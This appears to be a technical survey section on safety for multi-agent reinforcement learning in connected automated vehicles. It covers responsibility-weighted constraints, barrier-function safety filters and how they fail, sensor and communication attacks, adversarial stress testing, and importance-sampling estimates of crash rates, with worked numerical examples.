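CARGO first predicts how surrounding vehicles would respond to each possible action. From eight predicted responses, it estimates the action's tail risk $\rho(a)$, the average risk in the worst quarter of cases. It then builds a safer reference policy by shifting the current policy $\pi$ towards low-risk actions:

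$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{-\beta \rho(a)}$$

The constant $\beta$, which is 1 in the experiments, sets how strongly the reference policy avoids risk. A vehicle is responsible only for risk above what this reference policy would have produced.

Suppose a merging car accelerates or slows down with equal probability, and the tail risk is 2.0 if it accelerates and 0.5 if it slows down. The reference policy accelerates 18% of the time and slows down 82% of the time, for an average risk of 0.77. If the car accelerates, it is responsible for the excess of 1.23. If it slows down, it has no excess risk, even if another driver then causes a collision. R-CCMARL's credit can't make this distinction because it is based only on what would happen if the vehicle weren't there.

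After each proposed update, CARGO estimates every vehicle's cost and adds an allowance of 5 for estimation error. The total must be at least 5 below the limit of 75, so the estimate may not exceed 65. If any vehicle fails this check, CARGO looks for a nearby policy that meets the limits and reduces risk most for the vehicles responsible for it. If it finds none, it drops the responsibility requirement and tries again. If that also fails, it keeps the old policy.

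*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) creates a similar buffer through the penalty. The method gives a policy a small reward for staying below its cost limit, and this reward levels off so that it doesn't encourage ever greater caution. Such buffers help a team because after one vehicle's update has passed the check, another vehicle's update can still raise the first vehicle's cost.

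In the densest traffic, with four or five learning vehicles and as many simulated human drivers, CARGO succeeded in 31.0% of episodes, compared with 18.7% for the next best method. An episode counted as a success only if every vehicle on the ramp merged and there were no collisions. CARGO's crash rate was 56% below the lowest rate of any other method, but many episodes ended with neither a crash nor a completed merge. The comparison included MAPPO and an earlier safe merging method but not MACPO or MAPPO-Lagrangian, so it doesn't show whether assigning responsibility works better than giving each vehicle an ordinary limit.

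CARGO's safety guarantee holds only if the estimated cost plus the allowance is at least as high as the true cost. Teng and colleagues chose the allowance by experiment and state that this doesn't prove that the condition holds. The simulated human drivers follow standard traffic models with 5% random variation in steering and acceleration, which is much milder than the distortions produced by an attacker that searches for the most damaging one.

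CARGO's vehicles also decide from their own observations and, unlike R-CCMARL's, don't share camera features. A deceived vehicle could therefore endanger the others by driving badly, but it couldn't pass on the deception through shared features. Running R-CCMARL's attack on one CARGO vehicle, first without shared features and then with them, would show how much of the danger to the team comes from communication.

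## Correcting unsafe actions while the vehicle drives

A limit on expected cost constrains only the average, so a driving policy can meet it and still accelerate into an oncoming car. Training makes dangerous actions rarer, but the network can still produce them, especially on unfamiliar roads. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee found that vehicles using their safest policies collided 0.05 times per km on the training map and 0.59 times per km on a new one. To catch dangerous actions, a safety filter checks every action just before the vehicle executes it.

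### Masking, replacement and projection

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) sort filters by how they change an action. Every filter needs a check $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if the filter has verified action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The check may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one. It accepts an action only if every state that could follow is safe and has a verified action, so a vehicle that starts with a verified action always has another one available. Control engineers call this guarantee recursive feasibility, and many practical filters lack it.

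Suppose the policy at the left turn commands +3 m/s², but only braking at 2 m/s² or harder passes the check.

| Remedy | What the vehicle does | What the filter has to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Brakes at whichever rate from 2 to 7.6 m/s² the policy picks | All verified actions, before the policy chooses |
| Replacement | Brakes at 7.6 m/s², or at a random verified rate | One check and one safe fallback |
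| Projection | Brakes at 2 m/s² | The verified action closest to the policy's |

Masking is easiest when the policy has only a few actions. The filter sets the probability of each unverified action to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

If the policy would accelerate with probability 0.6, hold its speed with probability 0.3 and brake with probability 0.1, but accelerating fails the check, it holds its speed with probability 0.75 and brakes with probability 0.25.

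For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the policy's output to fit the verified range. Their method requires the verified range to have the same centre as the full action range. A car that can accelerate or brake at up to 7.6 m/s² would therefore have no usable mask when it must brake, because a range centred on zero can't contain only braking.

They compared the three remedies on a pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. All three prevented every safety violation, while the unfiltered policies still committed some violations after training had converged. On the drone, replacing unsafe actions with random verified ones earned the most reward and needed the fewest interventions. This ranking may not carry over to driving, because neither task included other agents. A car that suddenly brakes at a random rate may surprise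 the driver behind it.

### Learned goals and a fixed planner

In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a design in which the learned policy never commands the vehicle directly. They split the driving policy in two:

$$\pi_\theta = \pi^{(T)} \circ \pi_\theta^{(D)}$$

The learned part, $\pi_\theta^{(D)}$, turns the traffic situation into "Desires", which are a target speed, a lateral position on the road, and a label for each other car indicating whether the vehicle should give way, take way or keep its distance. The planner, $\pi^{(T)}$, is not learned. It finds the trajectory that best fits the Desires among those that satisfy hard constraints, which rule out leaving the road or coming close to where another car is predicted to be at about the same time.

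The planner treats the Desires as costs. If the ego vehicle would reach the point where two paths meet at step $i$ and the other car at step $j$, a "give way" label costs

$$[\tau(j-i) + 0.5]_+$$

where $\tau$ is 0.1 seconds and a negative result counts as zero. Arriving 0.2 seconds before the other car costs 0.7, and arriving at least 0.5 seconds after it costs nothing. A reckless label can change which trajectory the planner prefers, but it can't make the planner accept a forbidden one.

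The researchers tested this on a double merge, where cars from two roads meet and some have to swap sides. The learned part first imitated human drivers and then improved through self-play. For ten rounds, two groups of simulated cars took turns learning while the other group kept its policy fixed. The paper calls the experiment a demonstration because it relied on proprietary software, and it gives no collision rates.

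The hard constraints are also weaker than they sound because each planned trajectory covers only one second. At the paper's assumed speed of 16 m/s, a car braking at 7.6 m/s² needs 2.1 seconds to stop. A trajectory could therefore satisfy every constraint and still leave the car unable to avoid a crash after it ends. The paper doesn't prove that the planner will always find a permitted trajectory at the next step.

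### The barrier condition and how it fails

A control barrier function $h(x)$ is a function of the state $x$ whose non-negative values mark safe states. In the simplest driving case, it is the gap to the car ahead. The filter lets $h$ shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, so $h$ can't fall any further once it reaches zero. A filter that acts at fixed intervals uses

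$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,h(x_k)$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest fraction of the margin that the vehicle may lose in one step. The filter then projects the policy's action onto the nearest one that satisfies the condition. R-CCMARL used a similar inequality, but only as a penalty in training.

If the condition holds at every step, $h$ never becomes negative. But sometimes no available action satisfies the condition. For example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 14.9 metres from a stopped car. It can brake at up to 7.6 m/s², the filter updates every 0.1 seconds, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. At full braking, the car needs 14.8 metres to stop, so it can just avoid a crash.

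| Step | Speed at start | Gap at start | Largest loss allowed | Loss under full braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.00 m/s | 14.90 m | 1.49 m | 1.46 m |
| 2 | 14.24 m/s | 13.44 m | 1.34 m | 1.39 m |

Full braking satisfies the condition at the first step but violates it at the second, even though the car would still stop about 10 cm short. The filter then has no permitted action. Its designer may have added emergency braking for such cases, which would work here, but the safety proof no longer applies.

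A larger $\lambda$ leads to a more dangerous error, because the car can start braking too late to stop. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the condition lets the car hold 15 m/s until the gap is 3 metres, and full braking from there ends in a crash at 13.4 m/s. This happens because the condition compares the gap with the distance covered in one step, while the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. According to Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, no general method produces a barrier function that stays feasible when braking and steering are limited.

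### Looking ahead to a standstill

Their Backup-Horizon method replaces the current gap with the smallest gap that would occur if every vehicle started braking now. It repeats the following steps every 0.1 seconds:

1. Every vehicle broadcasts its state and its route.
2. The filter predicts each vehicle braking as hard as it can to a standstill while steering towards the centre of its lane. At 50 km/h and 6 m/s², this prediction covers 26 steps.
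3. For each pair of vehicles and each road edge, the filter finds the smallest margin along the prediction. This is the backup value, $B$. The filter treats vehicles as rectangles and subtracts a required clearance of 10 cm between vehicles and 2 cm from road edges.
4. The filter predicts again for a candidate action, with that action for one step and full braking afterwards. It permits the action only if every margin stays at or above $(1-\lambda)B$.
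5. The vehicle carries out the permitted action closest to the policy's.

In symbols, with $\bar{x}_{k+t}$ as the predicted state after $t$ steps of braking and $N$ as the number of steps until everyone has stopped,

$$B(x_k) = \min_{1 \le t \le N} h(\bar{x}_{k+t}), \qquad B(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,B(x_k)$$

In the example above, ignoring the clearance, $B$ is 14.9 − 14.8 = 0.1 metres. Under full braking the car moves exactly as predicted, so $B$ stays at 0.1 and the condition holds at every step. Holding 15 m/s for one step would lower $B$ to −1.4 metres, so the filter blocks that action. The braking argument also proves recursive feasibility in general, because full braking keeps $B$ non-negative whenever it starts non-negative.

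The method can also intervene gradually. At a gap of 20 metres, $B$ is 5.2 metres, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the filter requires braking of at least 4.9 m/s². With $\lambda = 1$, it only requires $B$ to stay non-negative. Model predictive shielding, a replacement method, uses this last test and switches to full braking when an action fails it. A shielded car could hold 15 m/s until the gap was about 16.3 metres and would then have to brake at its limit.

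Finding the closest permitted action exactly is hard, so the filter solves a simplified version of the problem and checks the result against the full conditions. If the result fails, the filter tries up to three repairs and brakes if none of them works. Braking always satisfies the conditions, so this fallback keeps the guarantee.

The condition for a pair of vehicles depends on both their actions, yet each vehicle has to choose its own action without knowing the other's. The method therefore divides the room between them. If two vehicles are a distance $d$ apart at some moment in the braking prediction, and $\varepsilon_{\text{veh}}$ is the required clearance, together they may use up

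$$\eta = d - \varepsilon_{\text{veh}} - (1-\lambda)B$$

With $d = 3$ metres, a clearance of 0.1, $B = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the two vehicles may use 1.9 metres in total. A vehicle gets the larger share if the other is ahead of it. If one car follows another with their centres 15 metres apart, the paper's formula gives the rear car 81%, or 1.54 metres, and the front car 0.36 metres.

Both vehicles measure their movement along the same fixed direction, so together they can't use more than $\eta$. Under an earlier equal split, each vehicle keeps its distance from the other's predicted braking path, which isn't enough when both leave their predicted paths in the same step.

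### Comparison with other filters

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee tested the filters on ten deliberately unsafe policies from early in training. They simulated 16 vehicles at a roundabout and 12 at an intersection, both modeled on real roads in Aachen, Germany. Each filter ran for 60 simulated minutes in total. A run lost the guarantee if, at any step, having all vehicles brake would no longer have kept the required clearances.

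| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step barrier, same vehicle geometry | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Best one-step barrier from earlier work | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Backup barrier with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
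| Backup-Horizon with an equal split | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 | 1.21 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Backup-Horizon | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

The second row differs from the last mainly in how far the filter looks ahead, so the longer horizon prevented the collisions. Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step where no action satisfied the conditions.

The advantage over shielding is smaller. Shielding was just as safe and nearly as fast, but it braked hard far more often. Shielding can only respond with full braking, so the fourth column counts all of its interventions, about 6.6% of actions. In a later test with the same starting policies, the Backup-Horizon filter changed 13.7% of actions. The filter therefore seems to intervene more often than shielding, but usually more gently.

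Computing each vehicle's actions separately also made the method fast enough for dense traffic. Each vehicle needed 12.6 milliseconds per step on average, compared with 80.6 for a version that computed all vehicles' actions together. With 20 or more vehicles, the joint version took longer than the 100 milliseconds available.

### The recorded-roundabout test

To compare the learned policy and filter with human drivers, the researchers used drone recordings of the same roundabout. They selected 112 periods when only cars and vans were present, which contained 1,264 human-driven vehicles and 115 km of driving. They then replaced each vehicle with a simulated one controlled by the policy and the filter. Each simulated vehicle entered at the recorded time, place and speed and followed the same route.

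| | Human drivers | Filtered policies |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Vehicles that stopped before entering | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Median jerk | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

The filtered vehicles had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14% shorter. About 90% of the time saved came before the merge. Human drivers had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating car when it was 3.9 seconds away, and the policies had the same chance when it was 1.4 seconds away. The filter doesn't account for right of way, so it permits an entry that forces a circulating car to brake, as long as that car can stop in time. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was almost four times as high, so the ride was rougher.

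The simulation contained no human drivers to react to the filtered vehicles. The test therefore shows what a roundabout full of cooperating automated vehicles could do, but gives little evidence of how one such vehicle would fare among people. The 115 km driven is also too short a distance to establish a low crash rate, since at the US crash rate given earlier, ordinary drivers would almost certainly cover it without a reported crash too.

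### Which attacks break the guarantee

The proof depends on three assumptions. First, vehicles move exactly as the model predicts. Second, they start in a state from which all of them can brake safely, and this stays true when another vehicle appears. Third, all vehicles cooperate and share their states and routes over a reliable link without delay. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee didn't train an adversary against the filter, but the attacks from earlier sections can be matched to these assumptions.

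| Attack | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|
| Distorted observations that only the policy uses | None |
| Distorted positions or speeds in the filter's own data | Accurate shared states |
| False or delayed messages | Reliable, delay-free communication |
| A hostile car that doesn't brake | Cooperation |
| A car or pedestrian that appears from a hidden spot | A safe state after each new arrival |
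| Extra forces on the vehicle, or a slippery road | An exact vehicle model |

The filter helps most with the first attack. Fan and colleagues' adversary makes the policy accelerate by distorting its input, and a filter with accurate data would override that action. It would also override unsafe actions caused by R-CCMARL's attack on camera images. An attacker who knows about the filter would target the radio link or the vehicle's positioning system instead. At 50 km/h, a position that is 0.1 seconds old is off by 1.4 metres unless the receiver corrects for the delay, and the required clearance is only 10 cm. False messages can also cause two vehicles to compute different values of $\eta$, which makes their shares incompatible.

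A hostile car is harder to handle because the filter predicts that every other vehicle will brake too. Suppose a circulating car travels at 10 m/s and could stop within 8.3 metres. The filter may let the ego vehicle enter and stop 9 metres in front of it. If the other car holds its speed, it reaches the ego vehicle in 0.9 seconds. A human driver with a reaction time of one second would hit the ego vehicle before starting to brake, so ordinary traffic can also violate the filter's assumption about braking.

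If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, $B$ is already negative and the filter can't restore the guarantee. The filter considers only braking along the lane, so its set of safe states is smaller than the feasible region, which also includes states where swerving would avoid a collision.

The vehicle model can be wrong even without an attacker. A car at 50 km/h stops in 16.1 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s², the limit in most of the tests. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², it needs 24.1 metres. A designer could always assume the weaker braking, but the car would then keep larger gaps than it needs in dry weather.

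### Filters that allow for errors

A robust filter requires the barrier condition to hold for every state that is consistent with the measurements. If $\hat{x}$ is the measured state and $w$ is an error of at most $\epsilon$ in each entry, the condition for an action $u$ becomes

$$\min_{|w| \le \epsilon}\left[\frac{dh}{dt}(\hat{x} - w,\, u) + \alpha\big(h(\hat{x} - w)\big)\right] \ge 0$$

Suppose the measured gap in the earlier example could be wrong by up to 3 metres. A reading of 14.9 metres might then mean a true gap of 11.9, which is too short to stop in, so the car would have to start full braking at a reading of 17.8 metres. The condition then covers any error within that bound, but not larger ones, even if an adversary chose the error or built it up slowly, as in the attacks that TCRL addresses.

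In *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control*, Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues (2023) combine such a filter with a learned policy that chooses between lane changes and several throttle settings. They tested it at an intersection in the CARLA simulator, where three connected vehicles met two human-driven cars that ran a red light and sent no messages. The researchers added errors to the observed positions and speeds of other vehicles. The table gives the number of collisions in 50 episodes.

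| Controller | No errors | Random errors | Steady errors for some vehicles | Steady errors for a period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust policy with barrier controller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary policy with the same controller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier barrier filter | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Learned policy without a filter | 33 | 41 | 36 | 30 |

The first two rows show that the barrier controller prevented the collisions, since making the policy robust changed nothing. But with no collisions in 50 episodes, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 6%. The errors were also random, whereas an adversary would look for the most damaging ones. The vehicles knew their own positions exactly, so the test did not cover false satellite positioning.

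The guarantee also has gaps. The text describes the robust barrier condition, but the printed control problem contains the ordinary one. The training reward penalizes steps where the controller finds no solution, which suggests that such steps occur, and the paper doesn't prove recursive feasibility.

Designers often settle for a weaker guarantee when other drivers don't cooperate. Krasowski and colleagues describe "legal" and "passive" safety, which don't count collisions that other road users make unavoidable. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety makes a similar distinction. Giving the ego vehicle all of $\eta$ would not be enough to extend the Backup-Horizon method to such drivers, because the filter would still predict that the other car brakes. The filter would have to allow for everything that car might do, such as holding its speed or accelerating, and this would rule out many of the short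 gaps that make the 14% saving possible. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee leave mixed traffic with human drivers to future work.

### When the policy leans on the filter

A filter can keep a policy from learning from its mistakes. If the filter replaces commands to accelerate at 3 m/s² and at 1 m/s² with the same braking at 2 m/s², both commands receive the same reward, so training does not favor the milder one. The policy may keep proposing dangerous actions, which matters if an attack later disables the filter or feeds it false data.

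Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways of learning from a corrected action. The program can store the policy's original action, the original action with a penalty for needing correction, the corrected action, or both the penalized original and the corrected action. In the drone task, storing only the original action with the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions under both replacement and projection.

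The Backup-Horizon paper uses the same idea to fine-tune its unsafe policies with the filter running. The penalty grows with the difference between the action the policy proposed and the one carried out after filtering. None of the 20 training runs had a collision. Fine-tuning without a filter, under a reward based on time to collision, caused 2.29 collisions per km.

When the researchers then switched the filter off, the policies had 0.04 collisions per km, down from 0.89 before fine-tuning. More vehicles also reached their exits, so the policies hadn't reduced collisions by stopping them. When switched on, the filter changed 6.1% of the policies' actions, down from 13.7% before fine-tuning. Policies fine-tuned with model predictive shielding also reached 0.04 collisions per km. Every filtered run included the penalty, so the experiment didn't test how dependent on the filter the policies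 would have become without it. The policies still need the filter, because 0.04 collisions per km is one every 25 km.

A barrier condition can also shape the policy without correcting any actions. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, published in May, turn the amount by which an action violates a one-step barrier condition into a penalty:

$$-\min\left\{\max\left\{-\frac{\psi}{\psi_{\text{th}}},\ 0\right\},\ 1\right\}$$

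Here $\psi$ is negative when the action violates the condition, and $\psi_{\text{th}}$ sets the violation at which the penalty reaches its maximum of 1. With a threshold of 0.2, a $\psi$ of −0.05 gives a penalty of 0.25. The reward was tested on simulated miniature vehicles with a top speed of 1 m/s at a four-way intersection. The score added one point for each vehicle that reached its exit, and subtracted one point for each collision and a small penalty for rough driving.

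| Safety reward | Average score over all settings | Spread across settings | Best score | Correction a filter would make to the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The barrier reward was much easier to tune, but a well-tuned time-to-collision reward performed almost as well. The averages also depend on which settings the researchers tried, and the two older rewards each had two settings to tune instead of one. The last column favors the barrier reward because the filter used the same kind of condition. The score doesn't separate collisions from completed trips, so it can't show which policy crashed least.

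The Backup-Horizon paper compared the one-step reward with a version that uses the backup value. It trained ten policies with each reward, and the trained policies then drove without a filter.

| Safety reward | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, new map |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Backup-Horizon | 0.05 | 0.59 |

On full-size vehicles, the one-step barrier reward was only slightly better than time to collision on the training map and worse on the new one. Looking ahead to a standstill helped much more, because the policy was penalized as soon as an action made a safe stop impossible, well before a crash was imminent. Towards the end of training, policies trained this way drove at 38% to 40% of the speed limit, compared with 47% to 51% for the other two rewards, so slower driving may explain part of the improvement.

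## Testing the trained policy

Wang and colleagues tested R-CCMARL with the attack it had trained against, and Fan and colleagues' transfer test of IGCARL kept the training junction. Tests like these check whether training worked, but a vehicle on the road will also meet opponents and layouts that were absent from training, so a release test has to include both. It also has to find failures and, separately, estimate how often they would occur in ordinary traffic. An attacker that crashes the ego vehicle in half of its attempts has found a weakness, but that figure doesn't estimate the vehicle's crash rate on the road.

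### A procedure in six stages

The stopping rules below are proposals based on the problems in earlier results. "The limit" is a crash rate that the team has derived from a risk target.

| Stage | What it can reveal | Result that should stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the policy, the safety filter and all settings | Results that depend on an unsaved version | Engineers can't reproduce the results from the saved version |
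| 2. Test without an attack | Crashes in ordinary traffic, excessive caution | Crash rate above the limit, or too many unfinished trips |
| 3. Test against the training adversary | Whether adversarial training worked | The policy still fails against attacks it practised on |
| 4. Train fresh adversaries against the frozen policy | Weaknesses that the training adversary missed | A plausible, avoidable crash that the team can't show to be rare enough |
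| 5. Test against held-out adversaries and on new road layouts | Overfitting to one opponent or map | Crash rate above the limit on any type of road the vehicle will use |
| 6. Remove each safeguard in turn | Which safeguards prevent crashes | A safeguard that the team relies on makes no difference, or losing one leads to frequent crashes |

Before the first test, the team has to freeze the filter and software versions along with the network's parameters, and choose the metrics and the number of runs. Otherwise it can pass by picking a lucky version. If a team saves 20 versions of a policy, each with a true crash rate of 1.5% per run, any one version has a 5% chance of completing 200 runs without a crash, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 63%. If engineers repair the policy after a failure, they return to stage 1, because the repair may cause new failures. An adversary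 that guided the repair no longer counts as held out.

The test without an attack comes early because a policy that fails it does not need the later stages. At the busy intersection, each R-CCMARL vehicle failed in at least 20% of episodes without an attack, so testing would stop at stage 2 no matter how well the method resisted distorted images.

Testing on new road layouts can matter as much as testing against new opponents. The policies trained with the Backup-Horizon reward, for example, crashed far more often on a new map than on their training map. *Adversarial Black-Box Testing of Self-Driving Vehicle Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning* (Nahorna, 2024) trained attackers on highways, merges, exits, U-turns and two-way roads, and compared the resulting collisions with records of real accidents. Test roads can also come from CommonRoad, which *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital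 Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes as a set of composable benchmarks for motion planning.

Engineers can switch off a safety filter and rerun the tests with the same frozen policy, but to remove a training constraint they have to train a second policy, because the constraint has already shaped the network. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* tests policies with the safety cages, a rule-based filter, switched off. In a dangerous scenario, a policy trained with the cages stayed at least 1.69 seconds behind the car ahead, compared with 1.53 seconds for one trained without them. Among policies with smaller networks, the one trained without cages collided in every test scenario, while the one trained with them had no collisions.

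### Fresh adversaries against a frozen policy

*Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, by Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, describes attacks on two policies that follow another car at a distance of two seconds, one trained by imitation learning and the other by reinforcement learning. The attacker drove the car ahead, with acceleration limited to 2 m/s² and braking to 6 m/s², and earned more reward the closer the follower came.

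| | Imitation learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 10 hours of manually designed tests | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest gap in those tests | 1.74 s | 1.11 s |
| Collisions in 50,000 attacked episodes | 11,227 | 16 |

Under attack, the imitation policy crashed about 700 times as often as the reinforcement-learning policy, although it had seemed safer in the manual tests because it never came as close to the car ahead. The attacks revealed that the imitation policy keeps accelerating to close a gap of more than two seconds even when the car ahead is already braking. All 16 of the reinforcement-learning policy's collisions happened when the car ahead could reach 35 m/s, above the 30 m/s maximum in that policy's training.

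These counts include episodes in which the attacker was still learning, so they are not crash rates. They also show why stage 4 can't require zero crashes. A capable attacker will usually find a way to cause one, and a strict rule would tempt a team to use a weaker attacker. The team should explain every avoidable crash, fix its cause if possible, and estimate how often the remaining ones would occur in real traffic.

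A weak attacker can make a fragile policy look robust. In one speed range tested by Kuutti and colleagues, the attacker needed an average of 2,451 of its 2,500 training episodes to cause its first collision with the vehicle driven by the reinforcement-learning policy. With half the training, it would probably have caused none. They also found that the attacker settled on one way of causing crashes in each training run, and that these ways differed greatly between runs, so a single run can miss most of a policy's weaknesses.

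To check the attacker, a team can plot crashes against the attacker's training time and keep training it until the curve levels off. The team can also plant a known fault in a copy of the policy and see whether the attacker finds it. A third check is to increase the attacker's perturbation bound and see whether its attacks become less effective, as they did against IGCARL.

### Searching for the most likely failure

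Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrated it on a prototype system that prevents aircraft collisions. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. At each step, the search algorithm chooses the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements. These choices replace everything random in the simulation, so the same choices always reproduce the same crash. The algorithm receives the reward

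$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a collision occurs} \\ -10000 - 1000\,d & \text{if time runs out without one} \\ -\log(1+M) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian, and $M$ measures how unusual the chosen behavior is. If only one quantity departs from its expected value, $M$ is the departure in standard deviations. A step in which everybody behaves as expected has no penalty, and a step with $M = 3$ has a penalty of $\log 4$, or about 1.4. A crash that needs little unusual behavior therefore scores best.

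The reward only approximates likelihood. The penalty is 2.4 for one step at ten standard deviations and 6.9 for ten steps at one standard deviation, so the search favors the single extreme step. Under the normal distribution that the method assumes, the extreme step is far less likely, because a step at $M$ standard deviations lowers the log probability by $M^2/2$. The total reduction is 50 for the extreme step and 5 for the ten mild ones. Engineers should therefore recalculate the probability of each crash that the search finds.

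Koren and colleagues found crashes with both a tree search and deep reinforcement learning. The crashes found by deep reinforcement learning were more likely to occur and took fewer simulator steps to find. The tested car ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, and the search exploited this. Early versions of adaptive stress testing needed a new search for each starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) set out to remove this requirement in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*.

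The search also tends to find crashes the car couldn't have prevented, such as a pedestrian walking into its side, and to find the same crash repeatedly. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the reward to address each problem. The first version counts a crash only if the car broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for more than a set fraction of the episode. In 1,000 sampled attacks with the original reward, the car was not at fault in most crashes. With the new reward, it had broken the rules in every recorded crash, and in most of them for over a quarter of the episode. In one such crash, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian directly ahead. The second version gives extra reward for a crash in which the road users' paths are, on average, far from those in earlier crashes.

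Lee also describes a differential version, which looks for situations where one system fails and another doesn't. This suits stage 6 because engineers can run it on the same policy with and without its filter to find crashes that the filter prevents, then swap the two systems to find crashes that the filter causes, for example by braking suddenly in front of another car.

None of these searches measures how often a policy crashes. Suppose policy A has one crash path with a probability of one in a billion, and policy B has a million crash paths, each with a probability of one in ten billion. The search finds a more likely crash path for A than for B, even though B crashes 100,000 times as often.

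### Estimating how often failures occur

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in a test and then corrects for the change. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of traffic sequence $x$ in natural driving and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The estimated natural crash rate from $n$ runs is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}_{\text{crash}}(x_i)\, W(x_i), \qquad W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

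where the indicator is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The method gives the right answer on average as long as $q(x)$ is above zero for every sequence that can occur naturally and lead to a crash.

Suppose another car cuts in during 1 in 10,000 natural runs, and the test makes this happen in half of its runs. Out of 1,000 test runs, 50 end in a crash, all of them after a cut-in. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

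$$\hat{p} = \frac{50 \times 0.0002}{1000} = 0.00001$$

or one crash in 100,000 natural runs. The same result follows from simple reasoning. About 500 runs included a cut-in, so roughly 10% of cut-ins led to a crash, and 10% of 1 in 10,000 is 1 in 100,000. Observing 50 crashes in natural traffic would take about five million runs. Chance variation in the number of crashes gives a 95% range of about 0.7 to 1.3 crashes per 100,000 runs.

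However, this estimate covers only crashes that follow a cut-in. Runs without a cut-in have a weight of about 2, so a single crash among them would add 0.002 to the estimate and make it about 200 times as large. With no crash in 500 such runs, the crash rate without a cut-in could still be as high as 0.6%. A test that focuses on one danger therefore needs separate evidence about ordinary driving.

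If the traffic model is wrong, more runs narrow the range around the estimate but don't correct it. Suppose real drivers cut in once in 1,000 runs. The true weight is then 0.002 and the crash rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times the estimate. The team can correct this later if it learns the true frequency. But if real drivers also leave smaller gaps than the simulated ones, the 10% figure is wrong too, and the team has to repeat the test. If the model contains no pedestrians, the estimate leaves out crashes with pedestrians who step out from behind a van.

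### The dense reinforcement learning testbed

Importance sampling becomes harder in long episodes because a run's weight is the product of the weights at each time step. If the test makes the other car's natural move half as likely at each of 30 steps, a run in which it makes all 30 natural moves has a weight of $2^{30}$, or about a billion. One crash in such a run would dominate the estimate. Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) by changing traffic only at selected moments. Most of the time, every car follows a model of recorded driving and the step's weight is 1. When a dangerous situation develops, a network sets the probability that the most critical car makes a hostile move, and the test divides the remaining probability among that car's other moves in their natural proportions.

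The network learns from a reward that is zero unless the tested vehicle crashes. For a crash it is

$$r(x) = -\,W_{\pi}(x)\, W_{b}(x)$$

where $W_{\pi}$ is the weight under the testbed that the network is learning and $W_{b}$ is the weight under the fixed policy that collects the training data. The penalty is largest for crashes that are common in nature but that the test samples too rarely. Learning therefore shifts the test towards naturally likely crashes, which makes the estimate more precise.

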